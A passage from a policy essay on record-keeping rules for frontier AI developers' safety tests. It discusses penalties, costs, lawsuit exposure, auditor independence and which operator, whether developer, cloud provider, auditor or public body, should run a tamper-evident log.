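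Finally, penalties have to exceed what a developer gains from a missing record. New York's penalties apply only to developers with annual revenue above $500 million, so its $1 million maximum for a first violation is less than 0.2% of a year's revenue. The federal bill would also set a maximum of $1 million, but would count each day of a continuing violation separately, so a failure that lasted 100 days could cost $100 million. Fines alone may not be enough if the missing transcript would have blocked a major release. Reviewers could remove the main reason to create a gap by treating any unexplained gap as a failed test, which would extend Brundage and colleagues' approach to refused access.

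### Cost, lawsuits and other objections

For large developers, cost is the easiest objection to answer. The SEC estimated that building a large broker's audit-trail system would cost $1 million, about the price of a single AAL-2 audit. The expensive parts are storing transcripts and checkpoints for years and adapting software that engineers change every week. These costs could be a burden for small developers, so a rule could exempt them or cover only their final tests and approvals.

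A more serious problem is that a developer required to preserve every failed test is also preserving evidence for people who may sue it. Its lawyers might advise staff to run fewer tests or to discuss bad results by phone. New York exempts incident reports from public-records requests, and a similar exemption could protect any records a regulator holds, although a court could still order the developer to produce its own copies. A rule could also exclude informal discussion and cover only test runs and formal decisions, which are harder to keep off the record. Good records also help a careful developer prove what it knew before an accident. Some legal exposure would remain, but a duty to preserve evidence would be pointless if the evidence could never be used against anyone.

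A developer could also comply and learn nothing, by keeping a flawless log of easy tests. A record rule can't prevent this, so an auditor still has to judge whether the tests were any good. The rule can at least make sure that the log works, by requiring the kind of trial that would have exposed the gap at J.P. Morgan Securities. It could require developers to try to alter a dummy record every quarter and report the result, and auditors could try to reconstruct a randomly chosen test from the log alone.

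Rule 17a-4, which for 25 years required write-once storage, supports the objection that technical rules become outdated. The usual answer is to put the goal in the rule and the approved methods in a separate list that officials update. The federal bill would require a review of its regulations on safety frameworks at least once a year, and officials could review a list of accepted hash functions and signature methods on the same schedule. But the goal must be specific enough for an examiner to test, unlike the "appropriate systems and controls" that the SEC rejected.

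### Who should run the log?

| Operator | Advantages | Weaknesses |
|---|---|---|
| The developer | Sees events as they happen and keeps its secrets in-house | Has the strongest reason to alter or omit entries |
| A cloud provider | Already runs large, reliable systems and has its own billing records | May own shares in the developer, depends on it as a customer, and sees only its own machines |
| An auditor | Knows what the entries should contain | The developer usually pays it and can replace it |
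| A public body | Doesn't depend on the developer's business and can impose penalties | May lack technical staff, attracts spies and hackers, and can come under political pressure |

An auditor that ran the log would also be checking its own work. Brundage and colleagues want auditors to avoid depending heavily on one client. They note that other fields often see a warning sign when 10% or 15% of a firm's fees come from one client, but they doubt those thresholds would suit frontier AI because there are so few companies to audit.

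The four can share the job. The developer is the best choice to write the entries, because it has the machines and the files, and anyone else would depend on what it sent them. The others could act as witnesses. Tolerating one dishonest witness requires four witnesses, which might be the auditor, a public body, a university and a rival developer, and readers would require signatures from three of them.

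A public body could do this cheaply, since it would receive a few hundred bytes at a time and run a short program. New York's new office will charge large developers for its costs, so it would not need taxpayers' money to take part. The office would also be the natural place to keep old tree heads when a developer changes auditors. Otherwise the new auditor would have to get the hashes used to check the developer's records from the developer itself.
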